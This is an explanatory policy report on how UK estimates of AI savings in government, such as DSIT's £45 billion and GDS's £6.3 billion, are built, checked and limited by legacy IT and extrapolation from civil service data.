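# Estimating the savings from AI in government, and how legacy IT and procurement limit them

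## What an AI savings figure counts, and who produces one

In January 2025 the UK government's *State of digital government review* estimated that fully digitising public services could yield more than £45 billion a year in savings and productivity benefits, or 4–7% of public spending. The review came from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then the ministry in charge of digital government. Such a figure is hard to interpret because it adds money a government could stop spending to staff time it could put to better use, and only the money can be cut from a budget. It also covers several kinds of technology, so the total doesn't show how much depends on artificial intelligence (AI).

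### Gross, net and cashable

In an invented example, a new AI tool saves each of an office's 100 staff half an hour a day. The office gains 50 hours a day, or 11,000 hours over a working year of 220 days. If an hour of staff time costs £25, including pensions and overheads, those hours are worth £275,000. This is the *gross benefit*, the value of the time or money saved before deducting the cost of achieving the saving.

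Suppose that licences, training, connecting the tool to existing systems and checking its output cost £100,000 a year. The *net saving* is then £175,000.

But so far the office is spending £100,000 more than it used to, because it still pays all 100 salaries. To get money back, managers have to make use of the freed time, for example by leaving posts empty when people retire. Fifty hours a day is the work of six or seven people, but it is spread across 100 people at half an hour each, so suppose the office manages to do without three posts. That cuts the wage bill by £123,750. This is a *cashable saving*, meaning one that lets a government cut a budget or spend the money on something else. After paying for the tool, the office costs £23,750 a year less to run than before.

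The remaining 6,050 hours may still be valuable. If staff use them to answer letters sooner or make fewer mistakes, the office has a *productivity gain*, which means more or better output from the same budget but releases no cash by itself. If the half hours go to extra meetings, the public gets nothing, although the gross benefit is still calculated as £275,000. An official could honestly report a saving of either £275,000 or £23,750.

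The £45 billion has the same ambiguity. DSIT wrote of "savings and productivity benefits" together, and attributed the vast majority of them to less manual work for public servants, which saves staff time but does not by itself save money. The department's press release two days earlier, *Archaic tech sees public sector miss £45 billion annual savings*, was worded more loosely. In it, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, called the sum a "£45 billion jackpot" and compared it with the hole in the public finances that his government said it had inherited. The release also said the money would more than pay for every primary school in the UK for a year. Those comparisons make sense only if the whole sum is cashable.

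The Treasury left the £45 billion figure out of the Spending Review of June 2025, which set departments' budgets. When an MP asked why, Darren Jones, then Chief Secretary to the Treasury, called it "a long-term estimate of the potential benefits" in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). He pointed instead to a commitment that every department would deliver savings and efficiencies of at least 5% by 2028–29.

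### AI, older automation and online forms

Generative AI produces text, images or computer code in response to an instruction. Officials can use it to draft letters, summarise documents or search guidance. Its output can differ from one attempt to the next and is sometimes wrong, so somebody has to check it, which reduces the saving.

Rule-based automation is much older. The software follows steps that programmers wrote in advance and always gives the same answer for the same facts. The Ministry of Justice has a digital service that calculates prisoners' release dates, which is essentially arithmetic with sentencing rules. DSIT reports that the service has saved time for thousands of frontline staff. The Home Office worked with the tax and benefits departments to automate residency checks for more than 6 million people under the scheme that let EU citizens stay in the UK after Brexit.

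Some of the best results in DSIT's review came from interfaces (APIs), which are defined ways for one computer system to read from or write to another automatically. One API, which doesn't require AI, lets officers in 41 police forces fetch a driver's licence photo on a handheld device at the roadside. DSIT credits it with saving over 500,000 police hours.

Some services still run on paper, post and phone calls. DSIT found that 47% of central government services had no digital route. The Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency handled about 45,000 letters a day, even though more than 80% of its services were online, and the environment department ran over 500 services on paper forms. Moving such transactions to cheaper online routes is called *channel shift*. Sometimes the obstacle is legal. A business applying for a new vehicle operating licence had to advertise in a local newspaper, and software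 cannot remove that step until the rule changes.

DSIT's £45 billion total includes savings from all of these, and from simpler processes and lower fraud losses. A government could achieve part of that total without buying any generative AI, and it might do better to start with that part. The press release could easily give the impression that AI would deliver all the savings, because it presented the figure alongside the launch of two AI tools, Connect, for managing the queue to join the electricity grid, and Scout, for spotting problems in large projects.

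Putting a form online does not always remove the manual work behind it. People can apply online for Pension Credit, a benefit for poorer pensioners, but caseworkers then retype the details into several old systems. DSIT calls this a "digital veneer".

### What makes a system legacy

A *legacy system* is software or hardware that is out of support, that staff cannot readily update or that costs too much to keep, but that still runs a service. The UK government revised its official test on 17 August 2026. In the *Updated Definition of Legacy IT*, the deciding matter is whether continued use of a system "creates a persistent, unacceptable burden or risk". Age by itself does not count. A system is legacy if it crosses the threshold on any one of seven criteria:

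- The manufacturer or provider no longer supports it.
- Contracts or licences needed to run it have lapsed, with no suitable arrangement in their place.
- Too few people in the organisation know how to maintain it.
- It cannot meet the needs of its users or of the organisation.
- The hardware is outdated, too small, prone to failure or hard to repair.
- It persistently falls short of minimum cyber security standards.
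- It relies on another system that is itself legacy.

The last of these is new. In the March 2025 version of the *Guidance on the Legacy IT Risk Assessment Framework*, the seventh item was a record of past failures. Departments also scored each system on how likely it was to fail and how much harm a failure would do, and a score of 16 or more out of 30 made it "red-rated". Under the 2026 test, a modern application can count as legacy because of the old database underneath it. Earlier counts, including the much-quoted 28% of central government systems in 2024, are not directly comparable with later ones.

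American agencies do not share a definition of a legacy system. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in *Information Technology* (2025) that the Department of Defense calls a system legacy when it is due to retire within three years. NASA weighs how critical and how obsolete a system is, what it costs to run and whether it can meet security standards. Some agencies had no standard definition. GAO's list of the worst cases includes a 60-year-old Defense system that the department had no plan to modernise. Taken literally, the department's definition could exclude that system.

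The Police National Computer is a British example. It went live in 1974, and the National Audit Office, which audits UK central government, describes it as the main database of criminal records since then, used by every UK police force and 127 other organisations. In 2016 the Home Office launched a programme to replace it by 2020. The pilot of its successor began only in September 2025, according to the government's roadmap page *Upgrading outdated legacy systems*. *Law Enforcement Data Service*, the Home Office's equality assessment of the new system, gives 2026 as the planned year of replacement. For half a century, anyone who wanted to speed up police work with better software had to deal with a database designed in the early 1970s.

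### Who makes the estimates

Most published estimates come from organisations that stand to gain from the result. They are still worth considering, because the people who understand these systems usually run or sell them. But some producers are likely to overestimate the savings, and others to underestimate them.

When government digital units estimate savings, they are also making a case for their own work. The DSIT review that gave the £45 billion figure also reported that the public sector spends around 30% less on technology than its peers, and a large savings estimate makes that shortfall look expensive. Finance ministries want savings they can take out of a budget, so they tend to discount loose estimates. But they are also tempted to set efficiency targets without knowing how to meet them, because a target helps a tight spending plan add up. The Treasury also has reason to doubt the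 underlying data. Its joint review with DSIT found significant problems in how government funds, manages and tracks digital projects, according to a March 2025 statement in Parallel Parliament (2025).

Consultancies have an interest in big estimates because they advise on the programmes that follow. Bain & Company supported DSIT's review, according to the notes to the press release. Even so, the review treated the public sector's dependence on contractors, managed service providers and IT consultants as a problem. It put spending on them at £14.5 billion in 2023, 55% of the public sector's digital total. Vendors have the simplest interest, since they sell the licences, and a gross figure for hours saved by keen users makes a better advertisement than a net one.

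A big official number is useful to think tanks because they want influence. In 2026 Laxshia Ganesharatnam and Joe Hill of the think tank Re:State cited the £45 billion figure in a paper on outdated government IT. City AM then repeated it in *Taxpayers on the hook over ‘dangerously outdated’ government IT systems*, so all these sources give the same single estimate.

### Who checks them

Auditors have less at stake. The National Audit Office reports to Parliament, and the Public Accounts Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, questions senior officials about its findings. In January 2025 the Public Accounts Committee (2025) questioned the top civil servants from DSIT and the Cabinet Office about the National Audit Office's report on AI in government. That October, in an annual report covered by Computer Weekly, the committee described out-of-date IT as a "major challenge" to using AI across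 government.

More importantly for savings claims, the committee concluded in *Government services* (UK Parliament) that old systems and scattered data make it hard for departments to work out what their services cost. Without that information, a department has no *baseline* (the cost, time or output measured before a change), so an auditor can't later calculate what was saved.

GAO does similar work for the US Congress. For its 2025 report, it asked 24 agencies which three of their systems most needed modernising. It scored the resulting 69 systems on 16 attributes, such as age, vendor support and operating cost, and published the worst 11 without their names. One, at the Treasury, was 59 years old and ran on assembly code and COBOL, a business programming language whose code fewer and fewer people can maintain.

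The sharpest official criticism of the £45 billion figure came from the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, the MPs who oversaw DSIT. Its report *Rewiring the state* (2026) listed the figure under "hype" as a "supposed" saving and argued that such projections undermine the government's credibility and demoralise civil servants.

### The UK bodies, and where their work went in 2026

The organisations behind the British documents have changed twice since 2024. Until that year's election, the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, housed both the Government Digital Service (GDS), which built the GOV.UK website, and the Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), which defined legacy IT and kept the register of it. The incoming government moved both to DSIT and merged them into an enlarged GDS. The Incubator for AI and the Geospatial Commission also became part of it,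 according to POST's *Digital Transformation in Government* (2025), a briefing from Parliament's science and technology office. "GDS" therefore means a larger body after the merger, and some guidance published months after the government announced the merger still uses CDDO's name.

In July 2026 Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister and broke up DSIT within days. Starmer had tied his plans for growth partly to AI. Burnham's stated priorities were the cost of living, devolution and social care, as Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, noted. The first report of the break-up, Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026), left the future home of GDS in doubt. A fact sheet the next day, the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), settled the matter:

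| Work | Before July 2026 | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government Digital Service | DSIT | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) |
| AI strategy and public sector AI adoption | DSIT | Cabinet Office |
| Science and innovation | DSIT | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade |
| Public Sector Fraud Authority | Cabinet Office | Department for Work and Pensions |

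The division of responsibilities is less clear than the table suggests. DCMS (2026) placed the Government Chief AI Officer inside GDS in an interim staff chart for September 2026, while the Cabinet Office is responsible for AI adoption across the civil service. Civil Service World's *AI strategy is only as strong as its digital and data foundations* (2026), a commentary published a week after the changes, warned that splitting AI policy from digital and data policy would make good decisions harder. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the committee that had criticised the £45 billion figure, was concerned that the departments taking over the work may lack the capacity to give it proper attention, as reported in Civil Service World's *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns* (2026). The department that published the figure no longer exists, and at least three others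 are now responsible for parts of the work needed to achieve the savings.

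## Building an estimate from the tasks in people's jobs

AI mostly saves staff time, so an estimate of what it could save a government usually starts from the pay bill. The analyst breaks each job into tasks, judges which of them AI could do, and works out how much the government pays people to do them. Economists call this the task-based method, and they had used it to study automation for years before governments took it up. It has six steps:

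1. List the tasks in each job.
2. Score each task's *exposure*, usually from 0 to 1, for how far current AI could do it or speed it up.
3. Estimate how many hours people spend on each task.
4. Assume what share of those hours AI would save, and what share of staff would use it.
5. Multiply the hours saved by pay.
6. Add up the results for every job.

For a whole workforce, the steps come down to one formula:

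*gross benefit = pay bill × share of time spent on exposed tasks × share of that time saved × share of staff using AI*

Analysts can base the first three steps on data of some kind. Step 4 is closer to guesswork, because it concerns how people will work with tools that many of them don't have yet. The table applies the formula to a pay bill of £20 billion, roughly that of the UK civil service, with invented values for everything else.

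| Time on exposed tasks | Share of that time saved | Staff using AI | Gross benefit a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 100% | 100% | £6.0 billion |
| 50% | 50% | 80% | £4.0 billion |
| 30% | 50% | 100% | £3.0 billion |
| 30% | 50% | 50% | £1.5 billion |
| 20% | 25% | 50% | £0.5 billion |

The top figure is twelve times the bottom one, and an analyst could defend either exposure share. Because the factors multiply, moderate caution about each one greatly reduces the total, and halving all three cuts it to an eighth.

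Exposure figures on their own can mislead. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that around 70% of UK workers are in occupations containing tasks that AI could perform or enhance. An occupation can count even if AI could help with only a small part of the work, so the figure gives little idea of how much time AI would save.

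### The Government Digital Service estimate

The best-documented British example is in the Government Digital Service's *Digital and Data Benefits framework* (April 2026), a guide for officials who have to justify spending on technology. GDS estimated that AI could save the civil service £6.3 billion a year, with £1.1 billion from cost reductions and £5.2 billion from productivity gains. To produce this estimate, it had a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) read about 200,000 civil service job descriptions and score more than 1.5 million tasks.

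For *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025), Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues used job adverts that 37 departments and agencies had posted between January 2019 and December 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, split each advert into tasks and gave each task an exposure score, at a computing cost of about $1,100. Tasks scoring 0.7 or more counted as highly exposed, and 30% of tasks met that threshold.

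The adverts don't say how long each task takes. Ledingham and colleagues assumed that employers list the most important tasks first, and that people spend more time on those. They therefore gave each task three quarters of the weight of the one before it (1, 0.75, 0.56 and so on) and scaled the weights to add up to a 37-hour week.

One example is a visa job with a salary of £38,680 and six tasks. The first two are processing visit visa applications and running remote printing for immigration casework. The language model scored them 0.8 and 0.9, so both count as highly exposed. By the weighting rule, they take up 53% of the week, which is worth £20,500 a year. The third task, handling complex visa applications, scored 0.6, which is too low to count. A score of 0.7 would have added £6,575. The scores are mostly multiples of 0.1, so scoring this one task a step higher would have raised the estimate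 for the job by a third.

If highly exposed tasks fill at least 80% of the working week, the analysts assume that the government could do without the post and count the whole salary as a cost reduction. Below 80%, they count only the time spent on those tasks, as a productivity gain. The visa job falls in the second group.

Ledingham and colleagues defend the 80% threshold as cautious, since earlier studies had called a job highly automatable at 70%. A threshold of 30% or less would raise the cost reductions alone to more than £10 billion, but they reject that as unrealistic because it would mean abolishing jobs in which most of the work still needs a person.

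Finally, the analysts scaled the results up to the whole civil service. Adverts lean towards middle and senior posts. Higher and senior executive officers, two middle-management grades, account for 47% of the adverts but 30% of staff. To correct for this, they gave extra weight to adverts for under-represented kinds of job until the mix matched the official workforce statistics. After this weighting, about 34,000 posts passed the 80% threshold, 392,000 had some highly exposed work and 90,000 had none.

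### Checking the arithmetic

GDS wrote that the £5.2 billion in productivity gains equates to "5.2m working hours". That is £1,000 an hour, more than any civil servant earns. Global Government Forum's *UK outlines methods to quantify benefits of digital investment in government* (2026), a trade press report, repeated both numbers without comment.

The hours are per week, as Ledingham and colleagues state, and the money is per year. Over 52 paid weeks, £5.2 billion works out at about £19 an hour, or £22 excluding six weeks of holiday. The average salary in the study, £39,819, comes to just under £21 an hour for a 37-hour week. The calculation is therefore sound, but anyone who relied on the official guidance would have understated the hours by a factor of about fifty.

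The other figures are also consistent. If £1.1 billion is 5.3% of salaries, the pay bill is about £21 billion, close to the "£20bn" in the study. The full £6.3 billion is about 30% of that bill. The posts the government could supposedly do without make up 6.7% of the workforce but 5.3% of pay, so on average they pay less than the rest.

Thirty per cent of pay is a large saving. The 5.2 million hours a week, spread over the 392,000 posts with some highly exposed work, come to about 13 hours each, or more than two and a half hours a day. That is six times the 26 minutes a day that GDS reported from its trial of an AI assistant. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the estimate covers any AI system and the trial covered one general-purpose tool, but most of the gap probably comes from step 4 of the method.

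The GDS estimate in effect leaves that step out. Once a task scores 0.7, all the time spent on it counts as saved, in every office where people do it. In the formula, the share of time saved and the share of staff using AI are both 100%, as in the top row of the table above. The estimate makes no allowance for staff who don't use the tools, for time spent checking the output or for the part of the task that AI can't do.

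Some of the other choices lower the total. Tasks that score below 0.7 are left out, although AI could presumably speed up many of them. Including the tasks that score between 0.5 and 0.7 raises the productivity gains from £5.2 billion to £10 billion. The analysts also counted only salaries, although they note that pensions and National Insurance can add as much as 40%. These omissions may offset some of the optimism, but there is no reason to expect them to offset all of it.

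GDS tells officials to vary their assumptions when they write a business case, for example by comparing a 15% cut in the time a task takes with a 30% cut. But it gave its own estimate as a single number, £6.3 billion. A 30% cut in the time that estimate covers would be worth £1.9 billion, and a 15% cut would be worth a little under £1 billion.

### Starting from transactions or occupations

*AI for bureaucratic productivity* (Straub, Hashem and colleagues, 2024), from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI and data science, starts from what the public asks government to do. It lists 377 central government services, such as applying for a passport or a criminal record check, and estimates that they handle about a billion transactions a year. Around 143 million of these transactions are complex but repetitive, meaning an official has to work through a series of steps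 and reach a decision.

The government stopped publishing transaction volumes on its Performance Platform after 2017, and the researchers found figures for only 118 of the 377 services. They estimated the rest from each service's type and the number of visits to its web page. Their model accounts for 81% of the variation in volumes where the true number is known, so the estimates are good enough for a rough total but risky for any single service.

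Straub and colleagues scored the work using a distinction from labour economics between routine tasks, which a programmer could write down as explicit rules, and non-routine ones. They treated a service as more automatable the more routine its tasks were. By that test, 84% of the complex transactions were highly automatable. The distinction predates generative AI, which doesn't need such rules, so the researchers used a separate scale to assess generative AI's potential in 20 busy services.

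The researchers did not forecast how much time AI would save, but calculated that cutting one minute from each of the 143 million complex transactions would save about 1,200 person-years of work a year. That is 2.4 million hours, worth a modest £50 million or so at the average salary in the GDS estimate. To match the £5.2 billion in productivity gains, AI would have to save an hour and three quarters on every one of those transactions. There is no reason to expect the two totals to agree, because much of the civil service does other work, such as running prisons and advising ministers. But an estimate based on transactions is easier to check later, because a department can time how long a passport application takes before and after a change.

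The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, covered the whole public sector in a 2024 report, *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce*. It took its tasks from O\*NET, an American database that lists typical tasks for each occupation, and used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 to assess them. It concluded that AI could partly automate more than 40% of public sector tasks and save almost a fifth of working time. The institute estimated that if the government used that time to employ fewer people, it would save £10 billion a year by the end of the current Parliament and £34 billion by the end of the next, after the cost of technology, training and redundancies.

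| Estimate | What the analysts counted | How they scored it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ledingham and colleagues, for GDS | Tasks in civil service job adverts | Language model, 0 to 1 | £6.3 billion a year gross, about 30% of civil service pay |
| Tony Blair Institute | Standard tasks for each occupation, whole public sector | Language model | Almost a fifth of working time; £34 billion a year net in the long run |
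| Straub and colleagues | Transactions with central government | Share of routine tasks | 1,200 person-years for each minute saved |

The totals in the table are not directly comparable because they cover different workforces and one is net of costs. The shares of working time are easier to compare. The Tony Blair Institute found a higher proportion of tasks that AI could affect than the GDS estimate did, but arrived at a smaller saving because it assumed that AI would take over only part of each task.

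### From exposure to gains

The economist Daron Acemoglu proposed a more cautious calculation in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He was estimating the effect of AI on the whole American economy, but the logic works for a government department:

*productivity gain = share of total costs in the tasks AI takes on × average cost saving on those tasks*

If a task accounts for 5% of an organisation's costs and AI makes it a fifth cheaper, the organisation's total costs fall by 1%. Acemoglu's estimate is cautious because of the values he used for the two terms. He started with the roughly 20% of tasks that earlier research had found to be exposed. He then assumed that only 23% of these would be worth automating within ten years, because buying, adapting and running an AI system often costs more than the labour it replaces. That left 4.6% of all tasks. He assumed a 27% saving in labour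 costs on these, an average from experiments on writing and customer support. Labour is only part of the cost of a task, so the overall saving on each was about 14%. The result was a productivity gain of less than 0.7% over a decade.

The same two discounts greatly reduce the GDS estimate. If 23% of the £6.3 billion of highly exposed work is worth automating, and AI saves 27% of the labour cost of that work, the saving is about £0.4 billion a year.

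I would not treat that as a forecast either.

The 23% comes from a study of computer vision. Fitting a computer vision system to each workplace is expensive, but a language model can work on many kinds of text with little adaptation. The 27% comes from experiments with 2023 tools, and AI has become far more capable since. The formula also counts only cheaper ways of doing existing tasks, so it leaves out the benefits of faster decisions and new services. The exercise does show how much of the £6.3 billion depends on two discounts that the GDS estimate doesn't apply.

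A stricter definition of exposure has a similar effect. Baranyai, who also worked from job adverts, counted a task as exposed only if a language model could do it at least twice as fast as a person with no loss of quality. About 10% of the workload met this definition.

### Job adverts as a record of work

An advert describes the job a manager hopes to fill. Ledingham and colleagues concede that adverts are promotional, that managers reuse old ones, and that the listed tasks may be the more interesting parts of the job. They suspect that adverts leave out routine administration, which AI could do more easily. If so, the estimate is too low. Their suspicion is plausible, but nobody has compared the adverts with the work postholders actually do.

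The main argument for using adverts is that O\*NET, the usual alternative, is cruder. It lists 13 tasks for economists, so every economist gets the same score. The civil service data contain 2,818 adverts for economists, with about 24,000 tasks. In a revised version of the study from August 2026, Ledingham and colleagues scored economists at 0.39 on average from the adverts, 0.53 from O\*NET and 0.61 from an international list of occupations. For some professions, then, the choice of source changes the score by about half. The three sources were much closer for lawyers and human resources managers, so standard lists don't always exaggerate.

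The assumption that people spend most time on the first task in the advert is weaker. It rests on conversations with hiring managers, and the authors say they have not formally tested it. If all six tasks in the visa job took equal time, the benefit would fall from £20,500 to about £12,900. But giving every task equal weight barely changed the total across the civil service, because in other jobs the exposed tasks come further down the list.

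Records of how people use their time would be better evidence. GDS itself recommends that departments estimate hours from the Office for National Statistics' time use survey, in which public sector workers record their activities. A department could also run its own survey of people in the few jobs that a planned tool would affect.

### A language model as the judge

Researchers use AI to judge what AI can do because no panel of people could score 1.5 million tasks, though the method sounds circular. To check the language model's scores, Ledingham and colleagues asked four experts to score a sample of 100 tasks without detailed guidance. One was an academic and three were civil service data scientists who had built AI tools. On average, the correlation between an expert's ranking of the tasks and the model's was 0.67, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

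That is reasonable support for the ranking. But the estimated savings depend on the level of the scores, because only tasks scoring 0.7 or higher count, and the language model tended to give higher scores than the experts did. The experts also disagreed with one another, with agreement of 0.53 on a standard measure for which 0.67 is the usual minimum. The authors take this as a reason to prefer the language model, which is at least more consistent. But the model could be consistent and still score too high, and the experts disagreed too much for the check to establish the right level.

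The August 2026 revision gives a better idea of how much the scores depend on the model and the prompt. Ledingham and colleagues averaged the scores of eight language models, using a new prompt and a larger set of adverts. The average score was 0.39, compared with 0.53 in the first version. They also tested the prompt by changing one part at a time. When they ran the same prompt twice, 95% of tasks stayed within 0.1 of their first score, compared with 86% when they removed the numbers that defined each band of the scale. They cite other research in which three leading models scored the same tasks using identical instructions, and the highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest.

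The scores fell by about a quarter, but the total rose to £7.5 billion, or 36% of a £21.1 billion pay bill, because the counting rule changed. The revised version drops the 0.7 cut-off and multiplies each salary by the job's average score, so a task scoring 0.4 now contributes 40% of its cost instead of nothing. Under the old rule, the new scores would probably have produced a total much smaller than £6.3 billion, since a task would have to score about two standard deviations above the average to reach 0.7. The authors also describe the result more carefully. They say the £7.5 billion measures technically exposed work, not realised savings, and that law, data, infrastructure and procurement all limit how much an organisation gains from what AI can do.

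The revision also gives reason to doubt the assumption that AI saves all the time spent on a highly exposed task. Ledingham and colleagues had a language model redesign 10,000 civil service jobs around AI. Of the new tasks, 66% explicitly involved reviewing or checking AI output, and assurance work rose from 8.7% to 14.5% of working time. No manager has tried these proposals, but they suggest that a good part of the saved time would go on supervision.

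Scores also go out of date. The version of Claude behind the £6.3 billion dates from October 2024, eighteen months before GDS published the figure, and AI can now do many tasks it could not do then. Rerunning the analysis with the same definitions might well find more exposed work. To address this, the OECD has designed an exposure measure that compares what AI can do in nine areas, such as language and social skills, with what each occupation requires. Analysts can update the AI side as the technology improves.

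Some evidence suggests that the scores capture something real. Ledingham and colleagues compared 949 groups of civil service jobs before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In the second year after the release, job adverts were about 10% lower than would otherwise be expected in groups whose exposure was one standard deviation higher. The link was weak in the first year and persisted into 2026. The researchers did not observe whether the offices were using AI, so they can't say that AI caused the fall.

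## Scaling an estimate up to a whole public sector

The £6.3 billion estimate covers the civil service, which employs about half a million people. The UK public sector employs roughly six million, most of them in hospitals, schools, councils and police forces. To estimate a total for the whole sector, analysts usually apply a saving found among the workers they have studied to the rest. The £45 billion estimate is the best-known British example.

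DSIT published the estimate with little explanation. Two months later, Chi Onwurah told witnesses at a hearing that her committee had seen only "a few bullets" on where the money would come from. Ministers explained the method piecemeal, in a letter that Feryal Clark, then minister for AI and digital government, sent the committee on 10 April 2025, and in written answers to Parliament.

### The three parts

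Clark divided the total into three, according to Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target*:

| Part | Amount a year | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simplifying and automating work | £36 billion | 78% |
| Reducing fraud and error through digital compliance checks | £6 billion | 13% |
| Channel shift | £4 billion | 9% |

DSIT listed the same three amounts in the notes to a press release. They add up to £46 billion, probably because of rounding. Unrounded amounts of £35.7, £5.8 and £3.7 billion, for example, would total £45.2 billion.

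The parts differ in how easily a government could turn them into cash. If a compliance check stops a fraudulent claim, the government keeps the money. When people apply online instead of by post, the postage bill falls at once, but a call centre costs about the same until it employs fewer people. The £36 billion is mostly saved staff time, which does not release cash by itself.

A member of the House of Lords asked what proportion of the total was cashable. Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, a DSIT minister, replied that it was "a sizable proportion" but gave no number. In reply to a follow-up question in May, DSIT gave no split between cash and non-cash benefits and no breakdown by department, saying the figure was meant to show "the value at stake". Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025) reproduces both answers.

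In the civil service estimate, cost reductions make up £1.1 billion of the £6.3 billion, or 17%. The same share of £36 billion is about £6 billion, and adding all the savings from fraud and channel shift gives £16 billion, around a third of the total. This rough figure counts all the fraud and channel shift savings as cash, though some would not be, and applies a civil service ratio to the whole public sector. But it gives some idea of what "sizable" could mean.

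Ministers also changed how they described the £36 billion. In April 2025 Jones attributed it to "automating routine tasks", which could include the rule-based software that departments have used for decades. In September another DSIT minister, Narayan, attributed it to using AI in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The amount had not changed, so either the analysts had meant AI all along or ministers had come to use "AI" for any kind of automation.

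The estimate may also include the same saving twice. Suppose an official spends ten minutes typing a posted form into a database. AI could read the form and save the ten minutes, which would count towards the £36 billion. Or the applicant could fill in the form online, and the same ten minutes would count towards the £4 billion. The Government Digital Service warns officials about this in its guidance on business cases. In their answers, ministers do not mention deducting anything for it from the £45 billion. Even if all of the £4 billion were double-counted, the total would still be above £40 billion, so this is a small problem compared with the scaling.

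### Three accounts of the evidence

The government has described the evidence behind the £36 billion in three ways.

- Clark told the committee that the Central Digital and Data Office had analysed central government, the NHS and the police, and that the government had scaled the results up to the whole public sector.
- Jones told the Lords that the government had scaled up analysis of the civil service, with "overlaying case studies".
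- Narayan told the Commons that it came from "350,000 public sector roles using Civil Service data", scaled up to the wider workforce.

It matters which account is right because the NHS is by far the largest public employer. If the analysts examined NHS jobs directly, they had to extrapolate mainly to schools, councils and social care. If they had only civil service data, they had to extrapolate to more than nine in ten public workers. The accounts may be compatible, since the analysts could have matched NHS and police jobs to similar ones in the civil service, but no minister has said they did.

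Jones called the analysis "bottom-up", meaning that it starts from individual jobs and adds them together. That fairly describes how the analysts treated the jobs they examined, but they applied an average to everyone else.

A sample of 350,000, about one public sector role in seventeen, is large enough that chance would hardly affect the result. But its size doesn't help if the people in the sample do different work from the people outside it, just as a survey of 350,000 car owners would give a poor estimate of how the whole country gets to work.

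### The £72 billion and the 31%

Public debate has mostly left out two other numbers in Clark's letter. The £36 billion was the lower estimate, and the upper bound was £72 billion a year. The letter also put the possible reduction in "baseline spend" at 31%.

The £72 billion probably explains why DSIT's original review gave a single sum, "over £45 billion", but a range of 4–7% of public spending. Replacing £36 billion with £72 billion raises the total from £46 billion to £82 billion. If these totals are 4% and 7% of public spending, then public spending is £1,150 billion or £1,170 billion respectively. Both implied spending figures are close to what the UK was actually spending, so DSIT seems to have published only the bottom of its range in pounds.

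The £45 billion, which the government described as conservative, is a low estimate of the most that the technology could save, not of what departments will save. Computer Weekly reported that the analysis behind the £36 billion estimated the *maximum* potential productivity benefits. The published accounts make no allowance for staff who don't use the tools or for projects that fail.

The upper bound of £72 billion is exactly double the lower bound of £36 billion. Two independent calculations would be unlikely to produce that ratio, so the bounds probably differ by a single assumption. It may be the share of the possible saving that departments would achieve, with 100% for the upper bound and 50% for the lower. This is a guess, but if it is right, half of the headline figure depends on the percentage chosen.

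The 31% is harder to interpret because it isn't clear what the baseline includes. There are two possibilities:

| If 31% of the baseline is | The baseline is | Per public sector worker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| £36 billion | £116 billion | £19,000 |
| £72 billion | £232 billion | £39,000 |

The second row looks more like a pay bill, because the average civil service salary in the job-advert study was just under £40,000 and salaries elsewhere in the public sector are broadly similar. If it is one, the upper bound depends on AI being able to take over 31% of all the work public employees do, and the £36 billion depends on about half that share. In the first row, the 31% applies to only half the workforce or half of its costs.

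Either way, 31% is almost the same as the 30% of civil service pay in the £6.3 billion estimate. The two analyses were separate, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but it suggests the government expected AI to save about as much of the average public sector worker's time as of the average civil servant's.

### When office savings meet front-line work

Suppose a regional government employs 100,000 people at an average cost of £40,000, so its pay bill is £4 billion. Of these, 15,000 are office staff and 85,000 are teachers, nurses and carers. A study finds that the office staff spend 60% of the week reading and writing documents and that AI could halve that, saving 30% of their working time. The finance minister wrongly applies the 30% to the whole pay bill and announces a benefit of £1.2 billion.

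The front-line staff also have paperwork, but less of it. Suppose AI halves the time they spend on it too. The true benefit then depends on how much of their week it takes up:

| Share of front-line week spent on documents | Benefit from office staff | Benefit from front-line staff | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% (same as the office) | £180 million | £1,020 million | £1,200 million |
| 30% | £180 million | £510 million | £690 million |
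| 20% | £180 million | £340 million | £520 million |
| 10% | £180 million | £170 million | £350 million |

The minister's figure could easily be double the real one, or more than triple, even though the office study was accurate and the arithmetic was correct. The minister would need a study of the nurses, because a larger study of the office staff wouldn't help.

The value of the time saved also differs between jobs. If AI saves every caseworker in an office an hour a day, the office can process more cases or leave some posts empty. If it saves every teacher in a school an hour of marking, the school still needs the same number of teachers unless it makes classes bigger. The hour may still be worth a lot, because teachers might plan better lessons or stay in the profession longer, but multiplying hours by pay doesn't measure either benefit.

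Extrapolation can also make an estimate too low. Councils process planning applications, parking fines and benefit claims, and some of that work is probably more repetitive than the average civil service job. But most public workers outside the civil service deal with people in person, so using an average from office work is more likely to make the estimate too high.

### The £23.7 billion for health, education and the police

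A year after Clark's letter, the Government Digital Service (GDS) published separate figures for three services in its *Digital and Data Benefits framework*. The figures came from "previous analysis" and show that GDS analysts had at some point used a different rate for each service. GDS gave only the amounts and the shares of tasks automated. The third column of numbers below is calculated from those two, assuming that the automated tasks cost about as much as the others. For scale, the last column uses the efficiencies of every kind that the responsible department reported in one year, taken from HM Treasury's *2025-26 departmental efficiency and savings performance* (2026).

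| Service | Share of tasks automated | Estimated benefit a year | Implied cost of all the tasks | Efficiencies reported in 2025–26 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health | 25% | £13.6 billion | £54 billion | £6.4 billion |
| Education | About a third | £7.5 billion | £23 billion | £1.0 billion |
| Police | 29% | £2.6 billion | £9 billion | £0.3 billion (whole Home Office) |

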